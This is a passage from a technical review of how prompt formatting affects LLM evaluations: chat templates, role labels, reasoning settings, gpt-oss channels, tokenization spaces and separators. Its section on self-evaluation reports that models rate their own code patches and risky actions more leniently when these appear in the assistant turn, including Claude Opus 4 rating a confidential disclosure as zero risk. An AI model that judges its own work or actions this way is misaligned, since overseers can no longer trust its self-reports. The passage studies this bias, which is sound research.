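Chat templates don't always preserve the roles that an experiment assigns. Gemma 3's template has no tool role, and it dropped the calculator message from the prompt. The model therefore received the same input as in the audit-only condition and got the same score, 30.0 percent. Chen and colleagues noticed this and excluded the result, but someone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the calculator label had no effect. The template also turned the system message into a user message, so the memory and user conditions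 both used user messages, and their matching scores of 96.7 percent don't show how the model treats different roles.

The size of the effect also depends on the wording of the audit request. Across five wordings, the memory message's advantage over the audit-only prompt on Qwen2.5-72B ranged from 6.7 to 53.3 points. The wording used in the main experiment gave the largest gap, and a request to "point out any wrong intermediate value by name" gave the smallest. Chen and colleagues suggest that this request raised the audit-only score and left less room for improvement. The audit-only score did rise, from 16.7 to 33.3 percent, but that can't explain why the memory score fell from 70.0 to 40.0 percent.

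The controls support a narrower claim than the study's headline. Setting a claim apart from the model's thought makes some models much more likely to identify it as wrong. Role labels, delimiters and descriptive words all contribute to this in some models.

### Naming an error and getting the right answer

The score counts only replies that name and reject the wrong claim, so a reply that silently recomputes the value and reaches the right answer counts as a failure. The results looked very different when Chen and colleagues also scored the final answers.

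| Condition | Llama 3.3 70B names the error | Llama 3.3 70B answers correctly | Qwen2.5-72B names the error | Qwen2.5-72B answers correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit only | 0.0% | 70.0% | 16.7% | 76.7% |
| User | 60.0% | 80.0% | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Calculator | 3.3% | 86.7% | 43.3% | 76.7% |
| System memory | 86.7% | 56.7% | 70.0% | 80.0% |

None of the changes in final accuracy was statistically significant. For Llama 3.3, the condition with the most named errors had the fewest correct answers, while the calculator condition had almost no named errors and the most correct answers.

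Chen and colleagues explain the gap with what they call addressability. Post-training gives a model much practice in responding to claims from others, but little in picking out and rejecting a sentence in its own reasoning. There may also be a simpler conversational reason. A user's claim that "5 × 16 = 96" calls for a reply, but a model that finds an error in its own working can just use the right number.

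Explicit correction matters when people need a record of what went wrong, but a higher score for it doesn't show that changing the role label made the model better at arithmetic. A self-correction study could find a large role effect if it counts named errors but none if it counts correct final answers.

Two studies can also measure the same thing and differ mainly in the role assigned to the text. Suppose one group leaves an earlier mistake in the model's reasoning and asks for a review, and another does the same but also copies the mistake into a user message. On the logic puzzles, Llama 3.3 would score 0 percent in the first study and 93.3 percent in the second. Readers who weren't told where the mistake appeared might take these results as conflicting evidence about the model's ability.

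The study also tested inserted claims rather than the models' own mistakes. Correction rates could be lower for a model's own mistakes, because the model may repeat the faulty step when it checks. The study kept only problems on which the model had already ignored the error, so its rates don't estimate how often models miss errors in ordinary use.

### Whose claims models follow

Role also affects which claims models trust when they can't easily check them. According to Chen and colleagues, Pan and colleagues found in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs* (2026) that most instruction-tuned models trust a user's statement over an assistant's statement about the same thing. Llama 3.3 rejected wrong claims more often when they came from the user, but those claims were about arithmetic or the order of items in a puzzle, which the model could check. When a model has only two statements to choose between,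 the role is one of the few cues available.

*How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) tested 27 models from three families and found that most relied more on a document's assertions than on a user's. Post-training strengthened this tendency.

A prompt can identify the source of a claim with a role marker or in ordinary words. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, varied the source of a suggested answer while keeping the answer fixed. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 on multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly. To each question they added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option, either as the user's own belief or as the view of a friend, a professor or a textbook.

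The models followed the user's unsupported belief more often than the same answer from an ordinary third party. They followed an apparently credible source far more often than the user. When told that the source had been right 20, 50 or 90 percent of the time, the models followed it more often as the figure rose. All of these statements were in a user message, so the wording alone produced the differences.

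Shapira and colleagues also varied the role that delivered a tool's result. In one condition, the model called a lookup tool and received the wrong answer in a real tool message. In another, the user reported that the tool had returned that answer. The real tool message was among the most influential sources, but the user's report influenced most of the models nearly as much. For these models, most of a tool's influence seems to come from the idea that someone looked the answer up.

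These results affect how to interpret tests of sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user prefers a wrong one. Such a test typically puts the wrong answer in a user message and counts how often the model switches. If the model would also switch when the same answer came from someone else, the test hasn't isolated deference to the user. To test for a desire to please, Shapira and colleagues told the models that only a private grader would see the reply. The user's false belief shifted the models' answers about as much as when the user could see the reply.

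A low sycophancy score can also mean that a model rarely changes its answer. In a test where half of the suggestions were right and half were wrong, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time and a more credible source's suggestion 27 percent of the time, so it resisted the credible source almost as much as the user. Sonnet 5's rates were 78 and 98 percent. Instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user also made models less responsive to other sources.

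Many sycophancy tests use a second turn, in which the user asks "Are you sure?" and suggests another answer. The model's first answer appears under the assistant marker, so the test combines the effects of the user's claim and the model's own earlier statement. Moving the first answer into the user's message would change both the wording and the role of this evidence against the user's claim.

### How models judge their own output

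Developers often ask a model to review its own work, for example to decide whether a code change is ready to merge. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) tested ten models to see whether the review depends on where the work appears. In the baseline, the work and the request for a rating were in one user message in a new conversation. In another condition, the work was in the assistant's previous turn, and the user then asked the model to rate it.

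Models tended to rate the same work as more correct and less risky when it appeared in the assistant's turn. The shift was larger for bad work than for good work, which made the ratings less useful for telling them apart. Khullar and colleagues measured this effect on GPT-5's own code patches with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patch that passes its tests gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen patch that fails. AUROC fell from 0.99 in the baseline to 0.92 when the patch was in the previous assistant turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. At an AUROC of 0.92, the model ranks about eight in 100 such pairs in the wrong order, compared with one in 100 in the baseline.

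In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Letting a model reason more didn't consistently reduce this bias.

Telling the model who wrote the work had little effect. Khullar and colleagues kept a patch in the user message and attributed it to the model itself, to another model or to no one in particular. A model's average ratings usually stayed within half a point on the ten-point scale. Telling a model "you wrote this" is therefore a poor substitute for putting the text in the assistant's turn.

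The strongest leniency seems to require both the assistant's turn and text that the model wrote itself. When the assistant's turn contained another model's work, the leniency was much weaker and often absent. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 still had an AUROC of 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's patches in that position. The baseline also differs from the other conditions in its conversation history and in the wording of the request, but these differences should affect work from any author.

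This fits G. and Lindsey's finding that a model becomes more certain both in the assistant turn and on its own text. But they didn't measure ratings, so greater certainty is only a possible cause of the leniency.

Researchers often test self-evaluation on a fixed set of examples so that every model rates the same work. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that such a test can miss the bias even if the examples appear in the assistant's turn, because the model didn't write them. A test that pastes the model's own output into a user message can also miss it. To find out how a coding agent will rate its own patches during a task, the experimenter has to let it write the patches and ask for the ratings in the same conversation.

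### When someone else writes the assistant's turn

Experiments on self-correction and self-evaluation often put text the model didn't write in the assistant's turn, as Chen and colleagues did with wrong claims. The message list labels this text as the model's own, but the model may respond to it differently than to text it generated.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice when someone else's text is inserted into their own. They used simple preference questions, such as whether a model would choose indie or blockbuster games, and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. After the model continued, they asked it whether someone else had written any of its previous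 text.

Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35 percent of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. It also often returned to its usual preference, including in 48.6 percent of cases where the inserted text was in its reasoning. In about half of those cases, it didn't identify the insertion when asked. Across the models, how well a model identified insertions was almost unrelated to how much it resisted them (a correlation of 0.08). Asking a model whether it noticed the inserted text is therefore not enough to rule out an effect on its answers.

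Longer transcripts gave less consistent results. Claude Opus 4.6 labeled most coding transcripts as not its own, including most of the successful ones it had written. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to label a transcript as their own if the coding task had succeeded. A "not me" answer can therefore reflect the task's outcome or a general tendency to answer that way.

Evaluation software can also reveal that a message was inserted. When Wang and colleagues reloaded saved conversations with Inspect, a framework for running evaluations, it added tags to GPT-5.2's assistant messages. The tags were visible only in the raw requests to the model. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned them as a sign that it hadn't written the text, and removing them substantially changed how often models denied writing the messages. Without the raw requests, the researchers could have mistaken a reaction to the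 tags for a model's ability to recognize its own writing.

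## Default instructions, reasoning settings and output channels

A chat template can also add ordinary text to the prompt, such as today's date, a reasoning level or a list of output channels the model may use. These lines usually come before anything the experimenter wrote. Some change from day to day. Changing a single word in one of these lines can shift a math score by more than 50 points.

### Dates that change between runs

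Hugging Face's version of the Llama 3.1 template gives today's date as "26 Jul 2024" unless the experimenter supplies another, so a rerun years later produces the same tokens. The Llama 3.2 template on Hugging Face takes the date from the computer's clock and uses 26 July 2024 only if the software can't provide the current date. The template for OpenAI's gpt-oss models also reads the clock.

| Model | Default date | Other default text |
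|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 26 July 2024 | knowledge cutoff |
| Llama 3.2 | today's date | knowledge cutoff |
| Qwen2.5 | none | sentence naming the model and its maker |
| gpt-oss | today's date | sentence naming the model as ChatGPT, knowledge cutoff, reasoning level, list of output channels |

Llama 3.2's chat template inserts the current date, so every rendered prompt will differ between a test in June and one in July, even with the same weights, questions and template file. A run that continues past midnight can contain two versions of the prompt. The serving engine vLLM also inserts the current date for gpt-oss, which makes the engine non-deterministic, according to a comment in its code.

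Experimenters can fix the date in both Llama templates by passing it as a parameter. The revised gpt-oss template in Carrigan's *Chat template cleanups + latest fixes* has parameters for the model's identity and reasoning level, but not for the date. To keep the date constant, experimenters have to edit that template or build the prompt with other software.

No published work appears to measure how much the date alone changes a benchmark score. The date clearly matters for questions about deadlines or ages, but it probably has little effect on an algebra problem. In gpt-oss prompts, the current date comes right after a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, and the gap between the two grows with each later rerun. This could make the model more cautious about recent events, but that would also need testing.

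The best available evidence is a small test described in a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*. A developer who needed a scheduling agent to treat the date as fixed told four models to behave as though it were 6 February 2026, then asked each one for the date. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash gave the requested date. GPT-5 mini gave 12 February, the date OpenAI had inserted, with the explanation that it was following the system message over the developer's instruction.

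This answer fits the order of authority that OpenAI describes for gpt-oss, in which system messages outrank developer messages. It shows that an instruction in the experimenter's prompt may not override a date inserted by the provider. The developer reported only one answer per model, so the test doesn't show how often this happens.

GPT-5 receives a date too. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API and got the right answer, even after adding his own system message. In the forum thread, another user posted what they said was GPT-5.2's hidden text. It includes instructions on tone and formatting, a default detail level of 3 on a scale from 1 to 10, and a number labeled "Juice", which the user took to be the reasoning setting. Text obtained this way may be incomplete or wrong, so it is a poor basis for reconstructing a prompt.

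### How a prompt sets the amount of reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Let c be the rendered prompt, z the reasoning and y the answer. The probability of the answer is then

p(y | c) = Σ p(z | c) × p(y | c, z),

where the sum covers every reasoning text the model could write. A setting that makes long reasoning more likely changes p(z | c), and through it the answer.

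Templates control reasoning in several ways. In gpt-oss, the system message contains a line such as "Reasoning: low", and OpenAI trained the models to reason at greater length when the word is "medium" or "high". Gemma 4 has a control token that turns reasoning on. Qwen3's template can turn reasoning off by starting the assistant's turn with an empty thinking block, which is an opening tag followed by a closing tag. Because the block is already closed, the reasoning z is empty and the model has to produce the answer y directly. The R1 template in Liu and colleagues' experiments adds only the opening tag, so the model's first token continues the reasoning.

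OpenAI published scores for both gpt-oss models at all three reasoning levels. The table shows some of them, in percent. AIME is a math competition, GPQA Diamond and MMLU test knowledge, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. Tau-Bench Airline tests customer service with tools, and HealthBench Consensus scores medical conversations.

| Benchmark | 20b, low | 20b, medium | 20b, high | 120b, low | 120b, medium | 120b, high |
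|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, no tools | 37.1 | 72.1 | 91.7 | 50.4 | 80.0 | 92.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, no tools | 56.8 | 66.0 | 71.5 | 67.1 | 73.1 | 80.1 |
| MMLU | 80.4 | 84.0 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 37.4 | 53.2 | 60.7 | 47.9 | 52.6 | 62.4 |
| Tau-Bench Airline | 32.0 | 42.6 | 38.0 | 42.6 | 48.6 | 49.2 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 84.9 | 83.0 | 82.6 | 90.6 | 90.8 | 89.9 |

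The smaller model gains 54.6 points on AIME 2025 between the low and high reasoning settings, but only 4.9 on MMLU. More reasoning can also lower scores. The smaller model scores lower on Tau-Bench Airline at high than at medium, and its HealthBench Consensus score falls slightly with each increase in the setting.

The reasoning level can also change conclusions about model size. On AIME 2025, the larger model leads by 13.3 points when both models are set to low, but by only 0.8 when both are set to high. The smaller model at high beats the larger one at medium by 11.7 points, so a comparison that doesn't control the reasoning level could wrongly rank the smaller model higher.

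OpenAI's headline scores for gpt-oss use the high reasoning setting, but the template defaults to medium. Someone who runs gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025 without tools and leaves the default in place should expect about 72 percent instead of 92, and could easily mistake the 20-point gap for a failed replication.

The output limit also has to suit the reasoning level. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b writes more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per AIME problem on average, so the 3,000-token limit in Liu and colleagues' experiments would be far too low for it. If the limit is too low, the high reasoning setting could score worse than the low one.

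### Whether earlier reasoning stays in the prompt

In a conversation with several turns, the template also determines whether the model's earlier reasoning stays in its input. Suppose a model receives a task x, writes reasoning z₁, makes a tool call a₁ and receives a result o₁. If the template keeps the reasoning, the model's next step depends on (x, z₁, a₁, o₁). If the template drops it, the next step depends on (x, a₁, o₁), so the model can see the tool call and its result but not the reasoning that led to the call.

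Developers give different instructions for handling reasoning from past assistant turns. OpenAI says that software should remove it for gpt-oss. Carrigan's revision of the template makes an exception for tool use, keeping the reasoning that led to a tool call until the model has given a final answer. An earlier version kept that reasoning permanently, as a user pointed out on Hugging Face, so the same saved conversation could produce different prompts before and after the update.

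MiniMax (2025), a Chinese AI company, tells users of its M2 model to keep all earlier reasoning and send it back with each request. The company found that many applications were dropping the reasoning, often because they used OpenAI's widely copied Chat Completions interface, which has no field for returning it. MiniMax published M2's scores both with and without the earlier reasoning.

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Difference |
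|---|---|---|---|
| Tau² (customer service with tools) | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

The SWE-bench difference is 11 of 500 problems and could be due to chance. The Tau² and BrowseComp differences are much larger. MiniMax doesn't say how many times it ran each test.

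A later study, *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), found the opposite effect. It tested several ways to shorten an agent's history. Deleting all earlier reasoning raised the average of four scores from 62.7 to 71.8 and cut the input by 63 percent. One score barely changed, from 69.1 to 69.2, while another rose from 44.2 to 67.4, a gain as large as M2's loss on Tau².

Training may explain the conflict. A model that learned to build on its earlier reasoning could do worse without it, while another might repeat old mistakes or handle a long history poorly. Neither source tests this by training one model both ways. The 2026 study offers "trajectory amplification" as a reason the effects are so large in either direction. A small change in the history can lead the agent to choose a different tool, which returns a different result and leads to different reasoning, until the two runs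 have little in common.

Experimenters therefore can't assume that either keeping or dropping earlier reasoning is neutral. The developer's recommendation is a sensible default, but experimenters who report an agent's performance have to say what they did with its earlier reasoning.

### The three channels in gpt-oss

Besides the reasoning level, the gpt-oss system message lists three output channels. They are part of Harmony, the format in which OpenAI trained these models. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss won't work correctly without it. Each message the model writes starts with a header that gives its role and its channel:

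- The analysis channel holds the model's reasoning. OpenAI did not train this text to meet its usual safety standards and advises developers not to show it to users unfiltered.
- The commentary channel holds calls to the developer's tools. It can also hold a short message telling the user what the model is about to do.
- The final channel holds the answer for the user.

An example on Hugging Face shows how the output channels work together. A user asks about the weather in Tokyo, and the request defines a weather function. The model first writes in the analysis channel that it needs to call the function. It then writes to the user in the commentary channel that it will look up the weather. A second commentary message is addressed to the function and contains the location in JSON, a standard data format. The software runs the function and adds the result to the prompt, and the model can then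 write its answer in the final channel.

The channel name consists of ordinary words between special tokens. The model generates it like any other text, so it can produce the wrong name. Software uses the header to determine whether to hide a message, run it as a tool call or show it to the user, so one wrong word can keep a good answer from reaching the user.

### Removing one channel from the list

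The original gpt-oss template lists all three channels in every prompt, even when the request defines no tools for the model to call through the commentary channel. In a discussion on gpt-oss-20b's Hugging Face page, a contributor proposed leaving "commentary" out of the list in such cases and tested the change on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a tool-use benchmark.

The test used a mode in which the request has no tool definitions. The benchmark describes the functions in the prompt text, the model writes its call in its reply, and the scorer parses the reply as code. The table gives the contributor's scores in percent.

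| Test | "Commentary" listed | "Commentary" removed |
|---|---|---|
| simple_javascript | 13.0 | 56.5 |
| simple_java | 18.0 | 60.5 |
| live_relevance | 3.1 | 41.4 |
| simple_python | 1.8 | 36.6 |
| live_simple | 3.1 | 36.7 |
| multi_turn_base | 0.2 | 14.6 |
| irrelevance | 99.9 | 93.8 |

The irrelevance score fell because the test counts an unusable reply as a correct decision to make no call. The test offers only functions that don't fit the question, so the right response is to call none of them. With the original template, the model mostly failed to produce a usable reply and got credit for it. With the shorter list, it tried to respond, and the scorer marked some of those attempts wrong. A program that always returned an empty reply would score 100 percent, so the original 99.9 percent doesn't show that the model could recognize irrelevant functions.

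The contributor describes the earlier errors as silent failures but doesn't show the raw replies. The errors probably occurred because the model received function descriptions and put its calls in the commentary channel, as it was trained to do, while the software searched for them in the visible answer. If so, part of the loss came from how the software read the replies. A later version of vLLM treats commentary text with no recipient as visible, so it might recover some answers that other software would discard.

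All seven scores come from a tool-use benchmark, so they don't support the contributor's broader claim that the original template breaks nearly every task without tools. The contributor doesn't report repeated runs, but chance is very unlikely to explain gains of over 30 points on so many tests. vLLM's code for building gpt-oss prompts had already made the same change, removing "commentary" from the list when the developer has defined no custom tools.

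### Putting earlier messages back in the right channels

The software also has to restore these channels when it sends a conversation back to the model. bbrowning (2025), a vLLM contributor, found that vLLM made several errors when doing this for gpt-oss. It lost the reasoning that came with tool calls, left the "final" label off past answers, and didn't match each tool result to the function that produced it. In some conversations, it also kept reasoning that it should have dropped.

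Fixing these errors raised gpt-oss-120b's overall score on BFCL's multi-turn tests from 45.0 to 53.25 percent, with gains of 4.5 to 12 points on each of the four parts. Across a larger set of 4,441 tests, the number of replies that vLLM couldn't parse fell from nine to zero. bbrowning made the fixes together, so their separate effects are unknown. bbrowning also notes that scores vary somewhat between runs.

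Copying the model's output back into the prompt unchanged can also be wrong. When gpt-oss finishes an answer, it generates a special token that signals the software to stop. In later turns, the software should replace this token with the ordinary end-of-message token. OpenAI's written guide originally described this incorrectly, as an OpenAI employee confirmed in a Hugging Face discussion, although the company's formatting library handled it correctly. An experimenter who followed the guide exactly would have given the model an incorrectly formatted conversation history.

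When gpt-oss calls a function, it often puts a special token before the word "json" to mark the data format. vLLM leaves this token out when it rebuilds the call. According to a comment in vLLM's code, there is no clear evidence that including the token improves accuracy, and anecdotes suggest that leaving it out works better.

### Reproducing the scores for gpt-oss-20b

Differences in format or tools can keep an outside group from matching a developer's scores. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-20b solves 60.7 percent of SWE-bench Verified at the high reasoning setting, but didn't publish the full set of tools or the program that ran the tests. Mavrin (2026) tried to reproduce the result in *In harmony with gpt-oss*.

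Mavrin noticed in public logs that the larger gpt-oss-120b had called a file-editing tool named apply_patch 860 times, although no such tool was available. He took this as a habit from training and looked for others by prompting gpt-oss-20b without defining any tools and recording which ones it tried to call. The model tried to call tools for running commands, listing directories, searching and opening files, and he worked out their parameters from these attempts.

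OpenAI's guide puts a developer's tools in the developer message, but Mavrin found that the model called these tools reliably only after he moved their definitions to the system message. He doesn't give figures for the developer message. Compared with no definitions at all, defining the tools in the system message raised use of the directory tool from 29.4 to 98.6 percent of suitable prompts, and use of the search tool from 3.8 to 58.8 percent. OpenAI's own built-in tools also go in the system message, which may be why this position works better.

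Mavrin then wrote a program that sends and reads Harmony tokens directly, without converting the conversation to the Chat Completions format. His results closely match OpenAI's.

| Benchmark | Reasoning level | OpenAI's score | Mavrin's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | high | 60.7 | 60.4 | 56.2 to 64.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | medium | 53.2 | 53.3 | 49.3 to 57.7 |
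| AIME 2025, with tools | medium | 90.4 | 91.7 | 87.5 to 95.0 |

These scores are good evidence that outsiders can reach the published results with the released weights. They don't show how much the native format contributed, because Mavrin introduced the format and the tools together. Two other features of his program could also have raised the score. It asked the model to try again after a malformed tool call, up to ten times, and at high reasoning it restarted SWE-bench attempts that ran out of space until the model reached a final message.

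The size of the improvement is also unknown. Mavrin compares the published scores with a 26 percent score from the public SWE-bench leaderboard, but that score is for gpt-oss-120b, for which OpenAI reported 62.4 percent. He lists it next to gpt-oss-20b in his table and notes in a footnote that the smaller model should score no higher. That is a reasonable guess, but the comparison includes no run of gpt-oss-20b in the leaderboard's setup. Mavrin didn't run gpt-oss-120b in his own setup either, so his conclusion that mismatched software causes the 36-point gap between its two scores is untested.

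Separating the effects of the format and the tools would take four runs of gpt-oss-20b, one for each combination of format and tool set, all with the same retry rules. If the expected tools raised the score just as much through Chat Completions, the native format would matter little. If they helped only with native formatting, a report of the result would need to specify both the tools and the format.

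## Spaces, delimiters and rare tokens

The experimenter's own text can also cause problems. Two prompts that look the same on screen contain different tokens if one ends with a space. Changing the single character that separates worked examples has moved benchmark scores by more than 20 points.

### How one space changes the tokens

Before a byte pair tokenizer merges anything, it usually splits the text into chunks of about one word, and the space before a word goes into that word's chunk. Within each chunk, it starts from single bytes and applies its learned merges in order of priority until no more apply.

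Suppose a tokenizer has learned four merges, in this order: "o" + "r", "f" + "or", space + "for", and "for" + "t". Given "fort" with no leading space, it builds "or", then "for", then "fort", and returns one token. Given " fort" with a leading space, it also builds "for", but the third merge then joins "for" to the space. The fourth merge can't apply, so the tokenizer returns two tokens, " for" and "t".

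Even when a word stays in one piece, a leading space changes its token ID. In Llama 3.1, "D" has the ID 35 and " D" has the ID 423. The learned vectors for the two tokens have a cosine similarity of only about 0.6.

### The space before the answer letter

Many multiple-choice benchmarks end the prompt with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities of the option letters as the next token. The experimenter has to decide whether to tokenize the space after the colon with the prompt or with the letter.

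| Prompt ends with | Last tokens of the prompt | Token scored for option D |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" | "Answer", ":" | " D" (423) |
| "Answer: " | "Answer", ":", " " | "D" (35) |

Both versions spell "Answer: D", but the tokenizer produces the one in the first row when it processes that text in training data. It normally joins a space to the letter that follows, so a separate space token followed by a letter is rare in training.

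*Mind the Gap* (2025) tested both versions on 15 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-Neo families. The main benchmark was MMLU, with 14,042 questions from 57 fields. For post-trained models, the prompt used the chat template and put "Answer:" at the start of the assistant's turn. Besides accuracy, the study measured calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and computed

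calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. If a model is 80 percent confident on average in one group but gets 70 percent right, that group contributes a gap of 10 points, weighted by its size. The table shows six of the models, with all figures in percent.

| Model | Accuracy, separate space | Accuracy, space with letter | Calibration error, separate space | Calibration error, space with letter |
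|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 63.9 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3 | 82.6 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.3 | 58.0 | 7.4 | 1.7 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.2 | 60.3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81.9 | 83.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.8 | 74.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Tokenizing the space together with the answer letter raised MMLU accuracy in all 15 models, and the gain was statistically significant in 13. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct ranked first by 0.4 points when the space was a separate token, but Qwen2.5 72B ranked first instead, by 0.6 points, when the space and letter were joined. Joining them also improved calibration in 12 of the 15 models.

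The study repeated the test on five other benchmarks: ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, HellaSwag, OpenbookQA and TruthfulQA. Across all six benchmarks and 15 models, accuracy rose in 89 of 90 comparisons and stayed the same in the other. Qwen2.5 72B had the largest gain, 11.7 points. The paper's text attributes this gain to HellaSwag, but its full results show it on TruthfulQA, where accuracy rose from 63.3 to 75.0 percent. The same model gained 1.3 points on HellaSwag.

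The separate space did not work better, even though it makes the scored token match the one in the option list, where each letter also has no space in front ("D. Oxide"). Putting a space before each letter in the list, so that the joined token matched instead, didn't help either. Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.3 percent with the added spaces and 63.9 percent with the original list. When the options were labeled with numbers, both versions gave exactly 62.2 percent, because Llama's tokenizer never joins a space to a digit.

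With five worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B still gained 1.9 points from the joined version. When the model reasoned step by step before giving the letter, the gain shrank to 0.5 points and was no longer significant, probably because the reasoning had already determined the answer. When a model writes its whole reply, it also picks its own tokens, so the experimenter no longer chooses how the space is handled. The problem therefore mainly affects benchmarks that score letters directly, as many tests of base models do.

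*Mind the Gap* recommends tokenizing the space together with the answer letter and comparing models only in that form. The evidence for this is unusually consistent. The prompt should end right after the colon before the answer, and the harness should score " A", " B", " C" and " D".

### Word probabilities in reading research

Leading spaces cause a different problem in psycholinguistics. Researchers compare how long people spend reading each word with the word's surprisal, −log p(word | context), which is high for unexpected words. They usually calculate a word's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

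But a token with a space in front marks where a word starts, not where it ends. The probability of " sun" also covers texts that continue with "flower". The correct probability needs one more factor:

p(word | context) = p(tokens of the word | context) × p(next token starts a new word | context, word).

Suppose a model gives the token " sun" a probability of 0.10, and then gives 0.6 to tokens that end the word and 0.3 to "flower". The usual method assigns 0.10 to the word "sun" and 0.03 to "sunflower". These add up to 0.13, although everything that starts with " sun" has a total probability of only 0.10. The correct value for "sun" is 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06.

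The missing factor, the probability that the word has ended, is counted in the next word instead. If " rose" follows "sun" with a probability of 0.3, that figure is the product of the 0.6 probability that "sun" has ended and the 0.5 probability of "rose" once it has. The usual method gives "sun" a surprisal of 3.3 bits and "rose" 1.7, while the correct values are 4.1 and 1.0. The total is the same, but 0.7 bits that belong to "sun" are assigned to "rose". This matters in an experiment that looks for a slowdown at one particular word, especially since a reader can see the space and already knows that "sun" has ended. Multiplying the probability of "sun" by the missing factor and dividing the probability of "rose" by it corrects the error.

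### The character between worked examples

Benchmarks often put several solved examples before the question, with a separator between them. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed only this separator. It tested 30 characters: the line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols, such as "!", "#", "&", "?" and "|". The examples and the question went into one user message in each model's chat template. The table gives each post-trained model's lowest and highest accuracy, in percent.

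| Model | MMLU | ARC Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7 to 52.0 | 41.9 to 47.7 | 22.3 to 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.1 to 65.0 | 47.0 to 48.8 | 77.6 to 82.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.8 to 60.2 | 59.2 to 69.7 | 65.0 to 81.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.2 to 80.2 | 67.2 to 69.8 | 35.0 to 74.9 |

The effect depends heavily on the benchmark. Qwen's score varied by 25 points on MMLU but by less than 2 on ARC Challenge. The larger Llama model was no more stable than the smaller one on CommonsenseQA. The line break and "!" gave the best scores in most cases.

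GPT-4o's MMLU score ranged from 33.0 percent with "?" to 78.6 percent with "@", but it was between 65 and 79 percent with 27 of the 30 characters. OpenAI's interface didn't provide the probabilities, so the researchers had GPT-4o write its answers and used a text pattern to extract the letters. Some of the lowest scores may be too low because the pattern missed correct answers.

Su and colleagues say that the choice of character can put any model first, but this is true only if each model can use a different character. When the three smaller models use the same one, Qwen scores highest on MMLU with 25 of the 30 characters and Gemma with the other five, including the line break. Llama 3.1 8B never comes first, although it is only 2 points behind Gemma with the line break. The choice of a shared character still affects the ranking, since Gemma beats Qwen with the line break but loses to it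 with a comma.

The test format probably made the models more sensitive than usual. The published settings also remove the space between "Answer:" and the letter, so each example ends with text like "Answer:B", followed directly by the separator and the next question. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored at most 52 percent on MMLU in this format, but over 67 percent in both versions of the answer-space test, which gave it no examples.

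A new separator can also change the tokens next to it. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes an OpenAI tokenizer that lets many punctuation marks join the start of a word, as a space does. The Llama 3 and Qwen tokenizers extend this tokenizer. A "#" separator can therefore merge with the first word of the next question, so changing that one character also changes the word's token.

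Adding one line that told the model which separator to expect raised average scores. Qwen's average on MMLU rose from 49.7 to 63.9 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B's average on CommonsenseQA rose from 29.9 to 57.8 percent. But the added line did little to make the Llama models consistent. Llama 3.1 8B's range on MMLU narrowed only from 18.3 to 17.5 points, and the 70B model's range stayed at about 16.

Su and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on a public instruction dataset. Afterwards, its MMLU score varied by only 1.2 points across the 30 characters, so large swings are not inevitable. Su and colleagues don't give the model's range before fine-tuning, so it's unclear whether the training caused this stability.

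### A study that found no significant effect

By contrast, Jeoung, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PROMPTPRISM*, found no statistically significant differences when they replaced the blank lines between the parts of a prompt with single line breaks, tabs, other whitespace or a row of "#" signs. They concluded that models are robust to such changes.

| Separator | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.2 3B |
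|---|---|---|
| Blank line | 56.5 | 47.2 |
| Row of "#" signs | 51.3 | 43.8 |
| Single line break | 52.3 | 43.5 |
| Tab | 57.1 | 33.5 |
| Other whitespace | 54.5 | 39.8 |

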